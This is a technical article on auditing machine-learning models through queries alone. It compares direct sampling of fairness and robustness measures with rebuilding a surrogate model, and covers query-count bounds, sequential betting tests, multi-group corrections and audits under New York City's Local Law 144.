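# Auditing a machine-learning model by queries alone: estimating fairness and robustness with and without rebuilding the model

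## What a black-box audit estimates, and two ways to estimate it

In a black-box audit of a machine-learning model, an outside auditor can send inputs to the model and read its answers, but cannot see its parameters, code or training data. Companies that lend money or screen job applicants often keep their models private, so an outsider may have no other access. Even so, regulators increasingly ask for such audits. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated decision systems, and the auditing duties in the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act. Each query takes time or money, or counts towards a limit on queries, so the auditor needs to get a trustworthy estimate from few of them.

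Take a lender whose model reads 20 features of each applicant, such as income and existing debts, and answers yes or no. A protected group, meaning one that law or policy shields from unequal treatment, makes up 10% of applicants. An auditor wants to know how far that group's approval rate lies from everyone else's, to within 0.05 and with 95% confidence. (Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, also chose a lending company as their example.)

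The lender's model is the *target model*, written $h$. It returns $h(x)=1$ when it approves applicant $x$ and $h(x)=0$ when it refuses. A *query* consists of one input sent to the target model and the answer the model returns. This lender's model returns a label, yes or no, but some services return a score, such as a probability of repayment. The *input distribution* $D$ describes how often each kind of applicant appears.

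### Three properties of the lender's model

The *demographic parity gap*, which some authors call statistical parity, is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

$$\mu(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)=1\mid x_A=0]-\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)=1\mid x_A=1],$$

where $x_A=1$ marks members of the protected group. If the lender approves 50% of the protected group and 62% of other applicants, the gap is 0.12. Some authors drop the sign and report only the size. Ajarra and Basu keep it, because a reader of the audit needs to know which group loses. The gap belongs to the model and the applicants together: the same $h$ can have a gap of 0.12 in one city and none in another, and an odd rule for a type of applicant who almost never appears barely moves it.

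US employment regulators use a related test, the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. Whether a small gap amounts to a stronger version of this rule, as Yan and Zhang suggest, depends on the approval rates. A gap of 0.05 satisfies the rule if the better-treated group's rate is at least 25%. But a lender that approves 10% of one group and 5% of the other has the same gap and fails the rule, because the lower rate is only half the higher one.

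The parity gap also does not reflect whether applicants would have repaid. Equal opportunity, another common measure, compares approval rates only among applicants who would have repaid, and an auditor cannot identify them from queries alone. The two measures can move in opposite directions, so an auditor who measures only the parity gap may pass a model whose equal-opportunity gap has grown. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained neural networks on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. When they added a constraint that pushed men's and women's rates of positive predictions together, the parity gap fell from 0.17 to 0.004 and the equal-opportunity gap rose from 0.08 to 0.32.

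Robustness is the second property. The *disagreement rate* is the probability that the answer changes when a stated random rule $\Gamma$ alters the input:

$$r_\Gamma(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D,\;x'\sim\Gamma(x)}[h(x)\neq h(x')].$$

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) defines robustness by this formula, so a high robustness value means a fragile model. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the lender's 20 features is a yes/no item, such as whether the applicant owns a home, and that $\Gamma$ flips each one independently with probability 5%. Then one feature changes on average, and none change in about 36% of draws.

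The disagreement rate is an average, so it can be low even when the worst case is bad. A lender that decided on home ownership alone would have a rate of 0.05 under this rule, yet one false entry about home ownership would reverse any of its decisions. Someone worried about applicants gaming the form needs to measure the worst outcome over all permitted edits instead.

Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should get similar answers. Ajarra and colleagues measure departures from it with the same formula, except that $\Gamma(x)$ now draws a person similar to $x$. Deciding who counts as similar is the hard part. For the lender, an auditor might hold income, debts and repayment history fixed and redraw the features that ought not to matter. A stricter version of the principle requires similar answers for every pair of similar people, whereas a disagreement rate of 0.01 allows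 rare and possibly serious exceptions.

Flipping only the protected attribute does not measure group fairness. If the model never reads the attribute, the disagreement rate under this rule is exactly zero, but the parity gap can still be large because other features, such as postcode, correlate with group membership.

### Estimates and tests

An auditor who sees only some of the answers has to live with some error. The *tolerance* $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the auditor accepts, and the *failure probability* $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. An estimate $\hat\mu$ meets the standard if

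$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu-\mu(h)|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

For the lender, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, though the two need not be equal. The probability is over the auditor's random choice of queries, since $h$ does not change. If the audit yields 0.12, the auditor can report a gap between 0.07 and 0.17, using a procedure whose interval misses the true gap in at most one audit in twenty.

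A regulator may only need to know whether the gap exceeds some limit. Unlike estimating the gap, testing this takes more queries the closer the gap is to the limit. In the procedure of Pitsiorlas and colleagues, the auditor queries one person at a time and stops once the evidence for compliance or violation is strong enough, or after 4,000 queries. The stopping boundaries are working values without proven error rates. With a permitted gap of 0.05 and access to labels only, a model whose true gap was 0.17 took 191 queries on average. A model with a gap of 0.09 took 2,349, and a quarter of its runs ended without a verdict.

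Tests also differ in which mistake they guard against. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the more serious error, from screening for one, where missing a violation is more serious. That paper and the one by Pitsiorlas and colleagues both use "tolerance" for the permitted gap, which is unrelated to the estimation error $\varepsilon$.

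Estimating the gap is harder than testing whether it exceeds a limit, as Ajarra and colleagues note, but an estimate is more informative. An estimate with error at most 0.05 shows whether the gap exceeds any limit more than 0.05 away from the estimate, while a test result of "more than 0.05" leaves open whether the gap is 0.06 or 0.6. A test also requires a limit chosen in advance, and Ajarra and Basu (2026) observe in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a valid limit is hard to set without knowing the social setting. Still, if the lender's auditor estimates a gap of 0.07, give or take 0.05, that does not establish that the gap is above 0.05.

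### With a copy and without one

An auditor can estimate the property in two ways. The first is to query the target model and fit another model, the *surrogate* $\hat h$, to the answers until it imitates the target. The auditor then measures the property on the surrogate and reports $\mu(\hat h)$, the *plug-in estimate*, as the target's value. All the queries are used to fit the surrogate. Afterwards the auditor can run it on a million applicants without querying the lender's model again, and can use it to measure the gap, the disagreement rate and any other property. In their work on bias probes, Ajarra and Basu call this approach "search-then-estimate".

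The auditor can also estimate both quantities without building a copy. To estimate the gap, the auditor draws applicants at random from each group, queries the model on them and subtracts one approval rate from the other. To estimate the disagreement rate, the auditor queries the model on each applicant before and after the perturbation and counts how often the answer changes. The error in these estimates comes from random sampling, which statisticians know how to bound, whereas the error in a plug-in estimate comes mostly from places where the copy is wrong, and the auditor may not know where those are.

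*Distill-and-Compare* (2017), an early example of the surrogate route, audited four risk-scoring models by using transparent models to imitate them. By then, theoretical computer scientists had spent about two decades on property testing, the study of when one can check a property of an unknown function with fewer queries than it takes to learn the function. In 2022, Yan and Zhang asked a similar question about fairness. They wanted to estimate the parity gap with as few queries as possible, and asked whether the auditor has to learn the model at all. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) instead tests whether a model is fair. The auditor bets against the model's fairness and declares it unfair once the winnings pass a set threshold. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, whose 2024 paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, named the two approaches estimation "with and without reconstruction" and extended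 the contrast to robustness and individual fairness. They described the approach without reconstruction as unexplored. That is fair for the more sophisticated versions, but Yan and Zhang had already used plain random sampling as a baseline.

### Why either route can be the cheaper one

The argument for skipping the copy is that the auditor wants only one number, the gap. With 20 yes/no features there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible applicants, and $h$ is a list of one decision for each. An enormous number of different lists have the same gap, so an auditor who only wants the gap gains nothing by telling them apart. Random sampling also takes the same number of queries whether $h$ is a one-line rule or a huge neural network. A good copy is also a drawback for the lender because, as Ajarra and Basu stress, an auditor who can rebuild a model has in effect extracted it.

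This argument ignores what the auditor may know beforehand. Suppose the auditor holds the files of 100,000 past applicants, without the decisions, and knows that the lender approves everyone above some income and refuses everyone below it. The auditor sorts the files by income and queries the one in the middle. If that applicant is approved, everyone with a higher income is approved too, so one query settles half the decisions. Repeating this on the remaining files settles all 100,000 in seventeen queries, and the auditor can then compute the gap in those files exactly. Seventeen random queries would be nearly useless, because on average fewer than two would concern the protected group.

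Real models use more than one feature, but learning the model keeps part of its advantage over random sampling. A linear model approves an applicant when a weighted sum of the features passes a cutoff. For certain linear models and well-behaved input distributions, Yan and Zhang cite learning methods whose query count grows with the number of features but only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for random sampling. Tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.005 therefore multiplies the number of queries by a hundred for sampling and by roughly two for learning. At a tolerance as loose as 0.05, the advantage of learning is much less certain.

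This estimate is reliable only if the auditor's knowledge is correct. Suppose the lender actually applies a higher income cutoff to the protected group. Nine in ten files belong to people outside that group, so the search will most likely end near the cutoff for those people, and the auditor will report whatever gap the groups' incomes alone would produce. That estimate omits the discrimination the auditor set out to find. A large enough random sample would detect it, because averaging the lender's answers requires no assumptions about how the lender reached them.

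### Partial copies

Many methods reconstruct the model only partially. Yan and Zhang's main algorithms track every candidate model that fits the answers so far, and the auditor stops once the candidates nearly agree on the gap, even if they still disagree about many individual applicants. In their paper on model updates, Ajarra and Basu still class this as reconstruction because the auditor works within a known family of models and may need about as many queries as learning the model would take. How much of $h$ the auditor could predict at the end matters more than whether the method is called reconstruction.

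Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train two surrogates that both fit the model's answers, one with the largest fairness gap they can find and one with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values, and the next queries go to the inputs on which the surrogates differ most. On a deliberately biased classifier of online comments, this method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. At a tolerance of 0.05, they needed 80 and 452. These numbers do not carry over to the lender, because they are for a gap in how well the classifier ranks comments, not a gap in approval rates. Ajarra and colleagues instead build a partial description of $h$ by estimating only its largest Fourier coefficients, which record how its answers correlate with combinations of features.

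An auditor using Ajarra and Basu's bias probes learns a function, but not $h$ itself. Each query consists of two applicants, one from each group, and the lender reveals only the difference between its two decisions, $h(x_1)-h(x_2)$, which is $-1$, $0$ or $1$. The average of these differences equals the parity gap however the auditor pairs the applicants, provided each group's applicants follow that group's distribution. An auditor who learned the differences perfectly would know the gap exactly, but could not distinguish a lender that approves everyone from one that refuses everyone, because both return zero for every pair.

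## Settling the population, the access and the prior knowledge first

Before sending any queries, the auditor has to settle whose applications the audit covers, what the lender will accept and return, which facts about applicants are available, and what to assume about the model. Extra queries reduce sampling error but do not correct a mistake on any of these points.

### Whose applications count

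The parity gap depends on the input distribution $D$, so the auditor needs to decide whether $D$ means last year's applicants, next year's, or everyone who might apply. The auditor then needs a sample from $D$, but often has only a sample from a different distribution $D'$, such as census records or another bank's customers. With enough queries, the auditor can estimate the gap on $D'$ very precisely, but it may differ from the gap on $D$.

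In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) analyse this error, measuring the mismatch by the total variation distance $\alpha$, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to any set of applicants. They construct a case in which the error in the gap is exactly $\alpha$. Among applicants without a certain yes/no feature, the model approves half of each group. Among applicants with it, the model approves everyone in the protected group and nobody else. If no real applicant has the feature but a share $\alpha$ of the auditor's sample does, the true gap is zero and the measured gap has size $\alpha$.

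The error can also exceed $\alpha$, especially when the protected group is small. Suppose the auditor's sample matches the lender's applicants except that refused applicants replace approved ones in 5% of the protected group's cases. The group's measured approval rate falls by 0.05, an error equal to the entire tolerance. But the total variation distance is only 0.005, because the group makes up 10% of applicants.

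Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested the problem on census data, with a model trained to predict which Californians earn more than $50,000. The true gap between men and women was 0.01. When they measured it on residents of other states, the estimate was off by about 0.13 on average. In six states, including Nebraska and Utah, the measured gap was above 0.2, the limit the researchers had adopted. An auditor who knows how common each kind of applicant is in both populations can correct the mismatch by weighting each answer by $D(x)/D'(x)$. The correction fails for kinds of applicant missing from the sample, and an auditor who lacks $D$ usually lacks those weights too.

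New York City regulates which data auditors of hiring tools may use. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using such a tool without a recent bias audit. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to use data from the tool's actual use, unless there is too little for a statistically significant audit, in which case they may use other "test data".

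In practice, the data may still describe the wrong people. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 audits under the law. Three quarters of the reports relied on data from actual use and 16% on test data. Some test data had no evident connection to real applicants. In one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. The rule also lets auditors pool records from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

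### Asking the provider for the data

In P2NIA, the provider supplies the applicants. The auditor specifies the protected attribute and the number of records needed. The provider runs its model on its own records, so that each one contains a person's features, true outcome and decision. It then disguises the records and gives them to the auditor, who computes the gap without querying the model. The provider no longer has to keep an interface open for auditors, and the population mismatch disappears if the provider's records cover the right people.

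The disguise satisfies differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's record can affect what the provider releases. With a *privacy budget* of $\beta$, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any release by a factor of at most $e^\beta$. In the simplest version of P2NIA, the provider randomises every entry, and a yes/no entry keeps its true value with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)$. Two other versions generate artificial records that preserve the relationships among group, outcome and decision, and those within twelve randomly chosen pairs of columns.

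With a budget of 10, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that all three versions approached the true parity gap at similar rates as the number of records grew, while their black-box comparison approached a wrong value. On two measures that depend on true outcomes, the artificial records gave clearly smaller errors than the comparison, and the randomised records did about as well or better. But the comparison is weak. Its auditor draws each attribute uniformly from its possible values, whether or not such people exist, which an auditor with even rough population statistics would not do.

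The good results also come with little formal privacy. A budget of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000, and a yes/no entry then keeps its true value 99.995% of the time. Accuracy fell at smaller budgets because more entries flip. At a budget of 1, 27% of yes/no entries flip, so about 32% of the lender's records would be labelled as belonging to the protected group, and fewer than one in four of those labels would be correct. The auditor knows the flipping probability and can correct for it on average, but needs many more records to get within 0.05.

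P2NIA cannot measure robustness, because the auditor cannot alter an input and see the new answer. The artificial records would also be poorly suited to training a surrogate, since they need not preserve how the decision depends on most features. The auditor also has to trust the provider to label genuine records with the model it actually uses.

### What the auditor can send and what comes back

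An auditor who does query the model should first find out whether it returns labels or scores. Labels are enough to measure the parity gap. Scores give more information, but the auditor needs the lender's cutoff to turn them into approval rates. For tools that return scores, New York's rule uses the median of the whole sample instead of the cutoff and compares the share of each group that scores above it. This comparison can miss a disparity at the cutoff an employer actually uses. If half of each group scores above the median but nobody in the protected group reaches the top tenth, the comparison shows perfect equality, even though an employer who interviews only the top tenth would reject the entire protected group.

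If the model replies in text, the auditor needs a procedure for reading each reply as a yes or a no. Misreadings bias the gap when they are more common for one group. Suppose the lender refuses half of the protected group, and the auditor's software misreads 5% of those refusals as approvals but makes no mistakes on other applicants. The group's measured approval rate rises by 0.025, half the tolerance.

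The auditor also needs to know whether the lender will accept invented applicants. *Direct sampling*, or averaging the answers to random queries, can estimate the parity gap without them. Ajarra and Basu note that it works even when the auditor cannot choose the inputs and only receives answers for random ones. Methods that learn the model need informative inputs, which the auditor can either choose from a pool of real applicants or invent. Measuring robustness usually requires invented applicants, because flipping a few of an applicant's features rarely produces another real applicant. Some of these will be absurd, such as a person with a mortgage and no home. If the lender's form rejects them, the auditor measures robustness only to the changes that the form accepts.

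Some models give different answers to the same input. Suppose the lender's model approves a borderline applicant with probability 0.9 each time. The parity gap is still well defined, as a difference between average approval probabilities, and direct sampling still estimates it. But the answers to two identical queries about this applicant will differ 18% of the time, so an auditor should send some inputs twice before measuring robustness. Random answers are a bigger problem for methods that discard every candidate model inconsistent with an answer, because one unlikely answer can eliminate the correct candidate.

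De Vos, Dhasade and colleagues write in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* that providers commonly cap the number of queries to avoid overloading the model. An auditor measuring gaps by sex, ethnicity and age under one cap can use each answer for all three measurements if all three facts about the applicant are known. De Vos and colleagues found that sharing answers this way generally improved accuracy, but coordinating the queries in advance sometimes reduced it as the number of attributes grew. Their analysis assumes that the attributes are independent, which real ones often are not.

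### Groups and outcomes

To compute the parity gap, the auditor needs to know each applicant's group but not whether the applicant would have repaid. *Equalised odds*, a stricter relative of equal opportunity, requires both. It compares the groups' approval rates among people who would repay, and again among people who would default, and takes the larger difference:

$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Big|\Pr[h(x)=1\mid Y=y,\,x_A=0]-\Pr[h(x)=1\mid Y=y,\,x_A=1]\Big|,$$

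where $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay. A lender only learns $Y$ for people it lends to. Its records therefore cannot show how many of the people it refused would have repaid, which the auditor needs to know for either measure. P2NIA would face this problem with a real lender too. Its experiments avoid it because census data record everyone's income, whatever the model predicts.

Group membership is often missing too. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The four-fifths rule requires the impact ratio, a ratio of selection rates, to be at least 0.8. They calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% could have been if the unknown applicants were spread across groups like the known ones.

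Those bounds allow for the possibility that any number of the unknown applicants were selected. An auditor who can query the model knows the decisions and lacks only the groups, so the uncertainty is smaller, but it can still be serious. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 files. The lender approves 50% of the 1,000 people known to be in the protected group and 62% of the 8,800 known to be outside it. The other 200 people have no group label, and the lender approves 120 of them and rejects 80. If the 120 belong to the protected group and the 80 do not, the gap is 0.06. If the reverse is true, the gap is 0.16. Missing labels on 2% of the files can thus use up the whole tolerance, even if the auditor queries every file.

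### What the auditor can assume about the model

In Ajarra and Basu's formulation, an auditor who reconstructs the model starts with query access and a *hypothesis class*, the set of models the target is assumed to belong to. The class might consist of all linear models of the lender's 20 features. An auditor could base this assumption on the lender's documentation or on what similar lenders use. Disclosure laws may not help much. Local Law 144, for example, requires employers to tell candidates which characteristics a tool uses, but not how it combines them.

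An auditor who can invent inputs can easily test some beliefs about the model. Suppose the auditor believes the lender's model is linear and finds two applicants it approves. The auditor creates two new applicants by swapping some answers between the original two, such as home ownership and existing debts. Under a linear model, the two new scores have the same total as the two old ones, so at least one must reach the cutoff. If the model rejects both, it is not linear. Passing the test many times makes linearity more plausible but does not prove it.

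A more general check is to fit a model from the class, use it to predict the lender's answers for fresh random applicants, and then query the lender. If 300 predictions are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the fitted model disagrees with the lender's on at most about 1% of applicants. But only about 30 of the 300 will belong to the protected group, and 30 correct predictions still allow for about 10% disagreement within the group, which could shift its approval rate by 0.10, twice the tolerance. The auditor should therefore also test the fitted model on a large sample drawn only from the protected group.

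### Legal and contractual limits

Local Law 144 prescribes the impact ratio as its fairness statistic, and an estimate of the parity gap to within 0.05 may not give this ratio precisely enough. For example, approval rates of 50% and 62% give a gap of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.81. If the higher rate is known to be 62% but the gap could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.17, the ratio could be between 0.73 and 0.89. The law sets no minimum ratio, however. An employer violates it by using a tool without a valid audit or without the required publication and notices.

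The State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That may be changing. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicted more aggressive action from the city's enforcement agency and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

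The law makes employers obtain audits but gives outsiders no right to query or copy a tool, so outside auditors depend on the provider's terms of use. A ban on using the model's answers to build a competing product would probably not cover a surrogate used only to measure a gap. A ban on reverse engineering, or on training any model on the answers, could cover a surrogate whatever its purpose. Direct sampling avoids both problems, though a ban on automated queries could still stop it. An auditor who plans to build a surrogate should get written permission first.

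The table compares what the auditor needs for direct sampling, fitting a surrogate, searching within a known class of models, and P2NIA.

| | Direct sampling | Surrogate | Search within a known class | P2NIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population** | Random applicants from the right population | The right population for the final measurement; queries can come from elsewhere | A pool of applicants from the right population | Provider's records, if they cover the right people |
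| **Access** | Labels for random applicants; altered inputs for robustness | Answers to many inputs, and permission to copy | Consistent labels for inputs the auditor chooses | No queries, but a cooperative and honest provider |
| **Groups and outcomes** | Groups for the parity gap; outcomes too for equalised odds | The same, but only for the final measurement | Groups for the parity gap | Provider supplies both, where it has them |
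| **Model's form** | Nothing | A surrogate flexible enough to imitate the target | The correct hypothesis class | Nothing |

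## Sampling the property directly

With $n$ random applicants from the protected group and $n$ from everyone else, the direct estimate of the parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates in the sample:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i^0)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i^1),$$

where the $x_i^1$ are the protected applicants and the $x_i^0$ are the others. The auditor has to work out how large $n$ must be.

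### How many queries it takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent random quantities can stray from its expected value. If the $i$-th quantity lies in an interval of length $c_i$, the sum is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2\varepsilon^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$. Each answer moves $\hat\mu$ by either nothing or $1/n$, so every $c_i$ is $1/n$. There are $2n$ answers, so the squares add up to $2/n$, and

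$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu-\mu(h)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives $n=\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the auditor needs 1,476 queries per group, or 2,952 in all. Bounding the difference directly takes fewer queries than estimating each rate separately to within 0.025, which would require 3,506 per group because it allows for both rates being off by the full amount in opposite directions.

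Tightening the tolerance requires far more additional queries than raising the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the count from 1,476 to 2,120 queries per group. At 95% confidence, tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the count by 25, to about 36,900 queries per group, or 73,800 in all.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size and every pair of approval rates, which makes it cautious. In large samples the error roughly follows a normal distribution, and the 95% margin is

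$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_0(1-r_0)+r_1(1-r_1)}{n}},$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two approval rates. The margin is widest when both rates are 50%, and even then 769 queries per group bring it down to 0.05. If the lender approved only 10% of one group and 5% of the other, 212 per group would seem to be enough.

That last figure is unreliable, however, because a sample of 212 people with a 5% approval rate contains only about 11 approvals, too few for the normal approximation. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the approximation only if the sample contains at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals in each group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a flat prior over the four combinations of group and decision and updates it with the observed counts. The method then draws many plausible values of the gap and reports the range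 of the middle 95%.

All these figures assume that the auditor can choose applicants by group. If the auditor draws from all applicants at random, only about one query in ten reaches a protected applicant, so collecting 1,476 of them takes about 14,760 queries. The audit needs fewer than that, because those queries also include some 13,000 other applicants. Their approval rate is then known very precisely, so the protected group's rate can be less precise. With samples of different sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$, the bound becomes $2\exp\big(-2\varepsilon^2/(1/n_0+1/n_1)\big)$, and about 8,200 random queries are enough, 820 of them on protected applicants. This is still nearly three times as many queries as sampling the groups separately, because for a fixed total, $1/n_0+1/n_1$ is smallest when the two samples are equal.

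| Total queries at 95% confidence | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from each group, Hoeffding | 2,952 | 73,800 |
| Equal samples from each group, normal approximation | 1,538 | 38,400 |
| Random applicants, 10% protected, Hoeffding | 8,200 | 205,000 |
| Random applicants, 10% protected, normal approximation | 4,270 | 106,700 |

### Why the model's form does not matter, and why nobody can do much better

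This derivation does not use the number of features or parameters. When the auditor picks a protected applicant at random, the answer is yes with probability $r_1$, whatever rule the model uses. The number of applicants does not matter either, unless the sample covers a large part of them. If the auditor only wants to estimate the gap within a fixed set of 10,000 files, 1,000 of them from the protected group, about 540 queries per group are enough under the normal approximation, instead of 769.

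If an auditor knows nothing about the function, choosing each query based on earlier answers cannot reduce the number of queries needed by more than a constant factor. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994) proved this in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*. Any method that estimates the average of an arbitrary yes/no function to within $\varepsilon$, with failure probability $\delta$, needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ queries.

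Their argument also applies to the lender. Suppose one lender decides all 1,048,576 possible applications in advance by tossing biased coins. It approves each protected applicant with probability 47.5% and everyone else with probability 52.5%, so its gap is almost exactly 0.05. A second lender swaps the two probabilities and has a gap of about −0.05. An auditor who can estimate the gap to within 0.05 must be able to tell these lenders apart. Whichever applicant the auditor picks, the answer is an independent coin toss, so the auditor can only count how often the answers favour each group. Identifying the right lender 95% of the time takes about 1,080 answers. No method with a smaller fixed query budget can therefore guarantee the required accuracy. Direct sampling needs about 1,540 queries by the normal approximation. Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* surveys more sophisticated methods,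 which use fewer random bits but still need a number of queries of the same order.

Real lenders do not decide applications at random, and an auditor who knows a class of models that contains the target can sometimes get below this limit, although such classes have lower bounds of their own. An imperfect copy of the model can also make the sampled answers less variable. The disagreement rate is also an average of yes/no outcomes, so the same kind of calculation applies to pairs of original and perturbed applicants.

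### Stopping early

If the lender approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the disparity is obvious long before the 2,952nd query. But an auditor who checks the results as they come in and stops once the gap looks significant loses the usual 95% guarantee, which applies to one look at a sample whose size the auditor fixed in advance. An auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test after each tenth of the sample, and stops at the first significant result, will accuse a perfectly fair lender about 19% of the time.

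*Auditing Fairness by Betting* reports experiments on credit-default, income and health-insurance data using a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap arises by chance. Repeating this test on each new batch of data without a correction inflated the false-alarm rate. In the few cases where it detected unfairness sooner than the betting method did, its false-alarm rate was above 50%. Halving the significance level for each new batch, to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, kept the false-alarm rate under control on stable data but was slower than betting.

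In the betting method, the auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and queries one applicant from each group at a time. Before seeing the answers, the auditor chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, using only earlier results. The wealth then changes by the rule

$$K_t=K_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t\,(h(x_t^0)-h(x_t^1))\big).$$

If the approval rates are equal, the difference between the two answers averages zero, and no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow in expectation. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth *ever* reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the auditor can therefore check the wealth after every pair and declare the model unfair when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of declaring a fair model unfair.

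Suppose the lender approves 62% of applicants outside the protected group and 50% of those in it, and the auditor uses a constant stake of 0.24. In 31% of pairs the lender approves only the applicant outside the protected group, and the wealth rises by 24%. In 19% it approves only the protected applicant, and the wealth falls by 24%. The other pairs change nothing. The wealth grows by about 1.5% per pair and reaches 20 after roughly 200 pairs, or 400 queries. A real audit would take longer, because 0.24 is the best stake for this particular gap, which the auditor has to learn during the audit. The expected number of pairs is at most on the order of $(1/\Delta^2)\log(1/(\Delta^2\alpha))$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the true gap. The constants in the proof are too large to be useful for planning an audit, since they give about 69,000 pairs for a gap of 0.12.

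Those 400 queries show only that the gap is not zero. To test whether it exceeds a permitted 0.05, the auditor subtracts 0.05 from the difference in each bet, plays one game for each direction of the gap, and stops when the wealth in either game reaches 40. A true gap of 0.12 is 0.07 above the limit, so the audit takes roughly three times as long as the test against zero.

Betting can also produce an estimate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on checking dataset labels, uses a method that also works for the lender. For each candidate value, the auditor runs two games, one betting that the true value is higher and one betting that it is lower. The auditor rules out a candidate once the wealth in either game reaches $2/\alpha$. The remaining candidates form an interval that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, contains the true value throughout the audit. The lender's auditor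 could stop as soon as this interval was no more than 0.10 wide and report its midpoint.

When the gap is close to the permitted limit, a sequential test, which can stop early, may end without a verdict. For the model with a gap of 0.09, Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that a quarter of their sequential runs ended without a verdict, while a fixed sample of 4,000 queries gave the right one in all 20 runs. When the auditor could see the network's raw scores, the sequential test needed an average of 708 queries instead of 2,349. However, that version compares the groups' average scores, and two groups with the same average score can still have different approval rates.

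### Many groups and small groups

Suppose the auditor compares 20 groups with a common reference group and computes a 95% interval for each comparison. On average, one of the 20 intervals will miss the true gap. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the failure probability by the number of comparisons. Hoeffding's formula then gives 2,674 queries per group instead of 1,476. This increase is manageable. Most of the queries are needed because each group requires its own sample, which brings the total for 21 groups to about 56,000. In a betting audit, the correction raises the required wealth from 20 to 400, but this only doubles the waiting time because wealth grows exponentially.

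The Bonferroni test uses only the evidence from the group where it is strongest. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies ways of combining the evidence from all groups. Multiplying the wealths works well when most groups have a gap, because weak evidence from many groups adds up. In a simulation with 250 groups, three quarters of which had a gap, the product crossed the threshold within about 50 rounds. When only a few groups had a gap, the product had still not crossed it after 1,000 rounds, because losing bets on the other groups shrank it. Averaging the wealths performs about as well as Bonferroni in that case. A test that split its money equally between the average and the product came close to the better of the two in both cases.

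These combined tests show that at least one group has a gap, but not which one. Multiplication also requires the comparisons to be independent. They are not if the auditor compares every group with the same reference applicants, because one unusual applicant then affects all the bets at once. Averaging is still valid in that case.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap on a sample the auditor has already collected. The auditor repeatedly resamples the data with replacement, records the largest scaled error across all groups each time, and sets the margins from the 95th percentile of those errors. Unlike Bonferroni, this accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and women over 50. Small groups are a problem here too, because their estimates can be far off. A single margin wide enough for them would be too wide to be useful for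 the other groups, so the method has to scale the margin to the size of the group.

An auditor who only wants a list of groups to investigate can accept a weaker guarantee, a limit on the expected share of wrong flags. Cherian and Candès set this limit at 10% when they audited COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Using records on 6,781 people, they examined 58 subgroups defined by race, sex and age, and flagged those whose rate of false "high-risk" labels was more than five percentage points above average.

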